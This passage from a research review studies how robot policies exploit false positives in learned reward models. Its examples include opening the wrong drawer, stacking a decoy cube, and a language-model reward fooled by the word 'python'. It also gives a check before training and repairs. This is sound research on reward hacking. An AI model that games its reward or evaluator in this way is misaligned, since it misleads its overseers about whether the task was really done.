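The margins of error are about 3 to 5 points, so the last figure could easily be zero. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The published recipe rewards progress and ends an episode once Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer executions, wrong-object failures passed that threshold 89% of the time and successes 73%.

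An engineer watching only the success rate would have thought training on Robometer was working. Robometer's own score would have been even more misleading. It rose by 0.137 when policies trained on Robometer and by 0.062 when they trained on the true reward, although the policies trained on the true reward succeeded more often.

The researchers also trained a second initial policy, which had some earlier training on both reward models, and compared its behaviour from the same starting conditions before and after this training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while 45 successes became wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The new successes and new wrong-object failures therefore came mostly from attempts that had previously reached neither outcome, rather than from the policy switching between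 the right drawer and the wrong one.

The first set of policies then ran on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. All training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the behaviour transfers to a real robot, but not that a policy would learn it from real camera images.

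Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report such a case for RoboReward in *Robometer*. They trained a policy on a real arm, raising its success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer's reward and to 55% with RoboReward's. They attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its top score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended episodes too early and reinforced the mistake. They present Robometer as more reliable, and it was in this test, but the drawer experiments found the same kind of error in it.

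### How a good AUROC hid the problem

Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 executions. Its AUROC was only 0.539, barely better than chance, when distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures alone.

Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average over the kinds of failure:

A = λA_W + (1 − λ)A_N.

A_W compares successes with wrong-object failures, A_N compares them with other failures, and λ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures. The initial policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ = 72/424 = 0.17. A_N was 0.914, which gives

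A = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall AUROC is a poor measure of performance on wrong-object failures because they carry so little weight in it. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored all of them above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored them all below every success.

Robometer's score depends heavily on the kind of action and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. The researchers showed this by rescoring the same recordings with different instructions. The average score of executions that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01 with "pick up the cup". With "open the top drawer", it rose to 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for executions that had opened the top drawer. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer executions slightly higher than the top-drawer ones with that instruction.

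This is surprising for RoboReward, because its developers had tried to prevent it. In *RoboReward*, language models wrote new instructions for videos of successful robots, so that the same video also appeared in the training data as a failure or a near miss. The lowest score was meant for cases such as the robot handling a completely different object. Yet on the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as successes. Two drawers in one cabinet look much more alike than most pairs of objects, so the training data may have contained few examples this hard. *CriticHack* recommends adding failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

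Accuracy on recordings is still informative about how well a reward model trains policies. In simulation, *RoboReward* compared versions of a reward model from different stages of training and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained on the reward. On a real arm, it compared RoboReward-8B with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model that was less accurate on recordings.

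| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

In the paper's examples of scoring errors, the Gemini model gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to a run that opened the drawer. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel.

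A much less accurate model is therefore likely to be a worse reward. But the real-arm comparison reports only success rates, and in the *CriticHack* experiments success rates also rose while wrong-object failures increased.

### Which outcomes grow under optimisation

A short derivation explains why wrong-object failures grew even though they scored slightly below successes. Suppose the initial policy produces execution i with probability pᵢ, and the reward model gives it the reward rᵢ. An idealised learning algorithm picks new probabilities qᵢ that maximise

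Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β is the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one execution to another gains nothing, so rᵢ − β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) has the same value for all of them. Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β).

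If β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(rᵢ/β) is close to 1 + rᵢ/β. Adding up the executions with outcome c, and dividing by the total so that the shares sum to one, gives

q(c) ≈ p(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β].

Here r̄_c is the mean reward for that outcome and r̄ is the mean reward over all executions. An outcome becomes more frequent if r̄_c is above r̄, even if success has a higher mean reward.

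On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all executions, so the mean for other failures was about 0.18. The table applies the formula with β = 2.

| Outcome | Share before | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 1 + 0.32/2 = 1.16 | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 1 + 0.29/2 = 1.145 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 1 − 0.14/2 = 0.93 | 63.9% |

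The two outcomes that look like progress both become more common as the third becomes less common. This matches what the researchers saw when they compared executions before and after training.

They also tested the exact formula by reweighting the 512 recorded executions until the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Some discrepancy is expected because training can create new behaviour, while reweighting only changes how often recorded behaviour occurs.

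Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the means, because the exponential gives those executions the most weight. A diffusion policy turns random noise into a sequence of actions, so *CriticHack* reaches this regime by keeping the policy fixed and training only a selector that chooses one of 24 noise sequences. In one Robometer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 executions and successes fell from 12 to 4. This outcome is worse than one in which successes also rise, but an engineer would notice it much sooner.

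### Two cubes that compete for the same place

The average over all executions isn't always the relevant one. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour. Learning to favour one position therefore meant giving up stacks from the other, so stacks of the decoy traded off directly against stacks of the target.

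Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. When the decoy was there, stacks made with it averaged 0.67, while stacks made with the target averaged 0.55. Training the policy on Robometer's scores raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training it on the true outcome eliminated them.

The researchers then swapped the cubes. Stacks of the target now averaged 0.73 and stacks of the decoy 0.52, and training on the same reward eliminated the wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88%. They had predicted both results before training. If they had compared the decoy's 0.52 with the average of 0.34 over all executions, they would have wrongly predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase after the swap. Applying the rule therefore requires some knowledge of how the policy chooses between outcomes.

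In the second arrangement, Robometer's bias towards one position matched the right answer by chance. Testing only that arrangement would have produced excellent results, even though the reward fails when the cubes swap places.

### LIV, an embedding reward under optimisation

Of the learned rewards that *CriticHack* optimises, LIV is the closest to the frozen features discussed earlier. It encodes the final image and the instruction, and the reward depends only on the cosine similarity of the two vectors. *CriticHack* tests LIV only with the noise selector.

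Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 4 of 14 settings, all with the cubes and a blue decoy instead of a near-red one. The table gives totals for those four runs, with 64 executions each.

| Selector | Successes (of 256) | Wrong-object stacks (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81 | 72 |
| Trained on LIV | 16 | 177 |
| Trained on the true outcome | 226 | 17 |

LIV's similarity score rose by less than 0.01 in each of these runs, and it fell when the selector learned the task from the true outcome. So LIV ranked the outcomes in the wrong order, and small differences in its score were enough to steer the selector towards the wrong cube.

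Robometer's selector runs amplified the near-red decoy cube in two of five cases and the blue decoy in none, as one might expect if a blue cube is easier to tell from a red one. LIV showed the opposite pattern, so an engineer can't safely guess from the objects' appearance which mistakes a given encoder will reward.

LIV was not necessarily a good reward in the ten settings without a clear increase. On the drawer task, the change in successes ranged from −7 to +3 out of 64 executions, and only one change, a decrease, was larger than its margin of error.

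### A check before training

The rule needs only recordings of the initial policy, so an engineer can apply it before any training. The engineer runs the policy a few hundred times, labels each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores each one with the candidate reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other executions, training will probably make these failures more frequent.

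*CriticHack* used 120 to 512 executions for this check, about a tenth or less of a single training run. The check was right in all nine of the paper's full training experiments, and the researchers made seven of the predictions in advance. A person can supply the labels by watching videos. On videos of the real arm before reinforcement learning, Robometer averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning there too.

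However, it can miss failures that nobody has named in advance. If the gripper's shadow fooled the classifier in a few executions, those would be counted under "other failures", where the low scores of the rest would hide them, much as the overall AUROC hid the wrong drawer. Looking at the highest-scoring failures of every kind would help, similar to how Singh and colleagues asked a person about the highest-scoring images. Neither method can find a false positive that the initial policy never produces.

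An engineer who gets a warning can't solve the problem by training more cautiously. The table shows the average changes over five Robometer runs from the second initial policy, as the policy moved away from that starting point.

| KL divergence from the initial policy | Success (points) | Wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
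| 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping early, or penalising distance from the initial policy, would have reduced the harm only by giving up some of the improvement.

### Rendering the scene again with the other drawers put back

Wrong-object failures get their score from the movement of an object that the instruction doesn't name, so *CriticHack* removes that movement from the images. After each execution, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every unnamed object to its starting position, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named object stay where they were. Robometer then scores the new frames, with no change to its weights and no extra labels.

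On the initial policy's drawer executions, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The overall mean was 0.27, so the check predicted no growth. The table shows the training results and two controls. The cube figures are for the arrangement in which Robometer had favoured the decoy.

| Reward | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object | Cubes: success | Cubes: wrong object |
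|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Rendered again, unnamed objects put back | 31% | 16% | 82% | 0% |
| Rendered again, nothing put back | 28% | 26% | 8% | 59% |
| Zero if any unnamed object moved | 5% | 6% | – | – |

The second control gives no reward whenever an unnamed object has moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved that far, so this control withheld reward from nearly every success. On the real arm, policies trained with the successful repair succeeded about as often as those from ordinary Robometer training, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials rather than 24.2%.

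Augmentation and this repair both try to make the reward ignore something irrelevant. Augmentation changes the training images so that the network learns the invariance, though it may learn it only partly. The repair acts later, when the reward is computed. The unnamed drawers are always in their starting positions in the new frames, so the score can't depend on where the robot left them, even if the network would have responded strongly to them.

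But the repair removes only this one shortcut, so the score can still respond to the robot's pose, a shadow or the position of the named object. Augmentation with crops or colour changes is less exact but covers many images at once, and a classifier trained with it can score ordinary camera pictures. The repair needs a simulator during training, because nobody can put a real drawer back in a picture already taken. An image editor like the one that added clutter to ROSIE's training images might approximate the repair on real frames, but it could add its own errors.

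The repaired reward also does not penalise damage. A robot that knocks over a cup while opening the right drawer receives the full reward, because the program stands the cup up again before scoring. For tasks where side effects matter, an engineer would need to add a separate penalty.

### A reward that rose without a single success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. In the simulated Assemble-Nut task, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model classified the task as complete or incomplete, using frames from the episode so far. The policy trained only on these classifications. Over five runs, its reward rose, but it never completed the task. The model often labelled the task complete when the robot had only picked up the nut.

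This is exploitation, but the reward model also rejected almost all successes, which may have mattered as much. On clips cut from demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task and only 0.6% of those showing a finished one, so a policy that placed the nut correctly would have received almost no reward. Its balanced accuracy was about 48%, slightly worse than guessing. A quick test on recordings would have revealed this problem, but would not have revealed the problem with Robometer on the drawer.

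Gumbsch and colleagues improved the reward without changing any weights. A second model repeatedly rewrote the instruction, and the program kept a new version only if it scored higher on a handful of demonstrations. The score was the share of unfinished clips rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips accepted, so avoiding false positives counted far more than recognising successes.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
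|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pick and place a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |

In further experiments, which gave the reward only at the end of each episode, policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better than those trained with the originals. This held for the can even though the new instruction missed almost a third of the clips showing a finished task. False positives can teach a policy the wrong behaviour, whereas missed successes slow its learning.

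The demonstrations were all successful, so the unfinished clips show a robot on its way to success rather than the failures a policy might produce. The search can also select instructions that rely on shortcut features. For the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the chosen instruction required a small green dot to be visible near the spout.

### What carries over to small classifiers on frozen encoders

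RoboReward freezes its vision encoder and trains only the language model and the layers that combine images with text. Policies trained on its rewards still learned to open the wrong drawer, so a frozen encoder does not prevent this exploitation. But RoboReward's trainable part has billions of weights and takes an instruction as input. A small classifier head takes no instruction, so it can't match the text to the wrong drawer, but it can still learn that any open drawer means success if its training images never show the wrong one open.

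*CriticHack* includes one direct test of a small classifier, built as a control. It is a logistic classifier with weight decay, and its input is 256 numbers from the policy's own frozen image encoder. Of these, 128 are the average features of the last five observations, and 128 are the change since the start. The classifier learned from 384 labelled executions, 91 of them successful. The table compares policies trained on different rewards, all starting from the second initial policy, and gives changes in percentage points.

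| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Small classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × small classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| True drawer opening | +13.3 | −1.6 |

A classifier with a few hundred weights was a better reward in this scene than a general model with 4 billion parameters, and adding Robometer's score to the classifier's brought no benefit. The training data probably explain much of this. Three quarters of the labelled executions came from policies at earlier stages of the project, including some that had already trained on a learned reward, so the classifier was trained on the kinds of failure that optimisation produces. Luo and colleagues add false positives to their training images to cover such failures. The researchers did not train a version without the executions from earlier policies, on another encoder or with augmented images,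 so the experiment can't separate the effects of the labels, the frozen features and the weight decay.

The small classifier's average score also rose faster than its policies' success rate, going from 0.12 to about 0.46 while the success rate went from 23% to 39%. Some of the difference may come from real successes being scored more confidently, and some may come from other kinds of failure scoring higher than before, which a count of wrong-object failures would not include.

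The reweighting rule applies to any reward, including the all-or-nothing rewards of current assembly systems. For example, *PAKT* (2026) puts a small head on a frozen, pretrained ResNet-10 and gives a reward of 1 when the output exceeds 0.85. With such a reward, the mean reward for an outcome is the share of its executions that the classifier accepts. The following invented figures illustrate this for a robot that inserts a memory card.

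| Outcome | Share of attempts | Accepted by the classifier | Share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fully inserted | 20% | 95% | 84% |
| Card resting at an angle | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Any other failure | 70% | 1% | 3% |

This classifier correctly labels about 95% of attempts and accepts 22.7% of all attempts. It accepts angled cards more often than average, at 30%, so weak optimisation makes them more common. Under very strong optimisation, the idealised policy produces only attempts that the classifier accepts, and 16% of those are failures. The share of failures among the accepted attempts of the robot's own policy is therefore the figure to check before training. Accuracy does not show this share clearly because 70% of the attempts are easy failures.

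If a regulariser lowered the acceptance rate for angled cards from 30% to 15%, that rate would fall below the average, and weak optimisation would begin to make angled cards rarer. So a regulariser can be useful without eliminating a false positive, at least while the policy only reweights what it already does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. One false positive that a model could trigger with the word "python" cut its true success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%, while one that worked only half the time went unexploited. It is unknown whether a robot policy would also ignore an unreliable false positive or would learn to hold the card at exactly the angle that always passes.

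A brief search found no study that trains the same image classifier with and without augmentation, or on different frozen encoders, and then counts false successes as a policy is optimised against it. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with a network trained on frozen DINOv2 features. The rank correlation between scores and the true quality of the attempts was 0.64 for Robometer and 0.01 for the other network. But the two models also differ in size and in how they process language, and they were compared only on recordings. Eysenbach and colleagues varied both the regularisers and the training of the encoder, but judged the results by how well the policies did the task.
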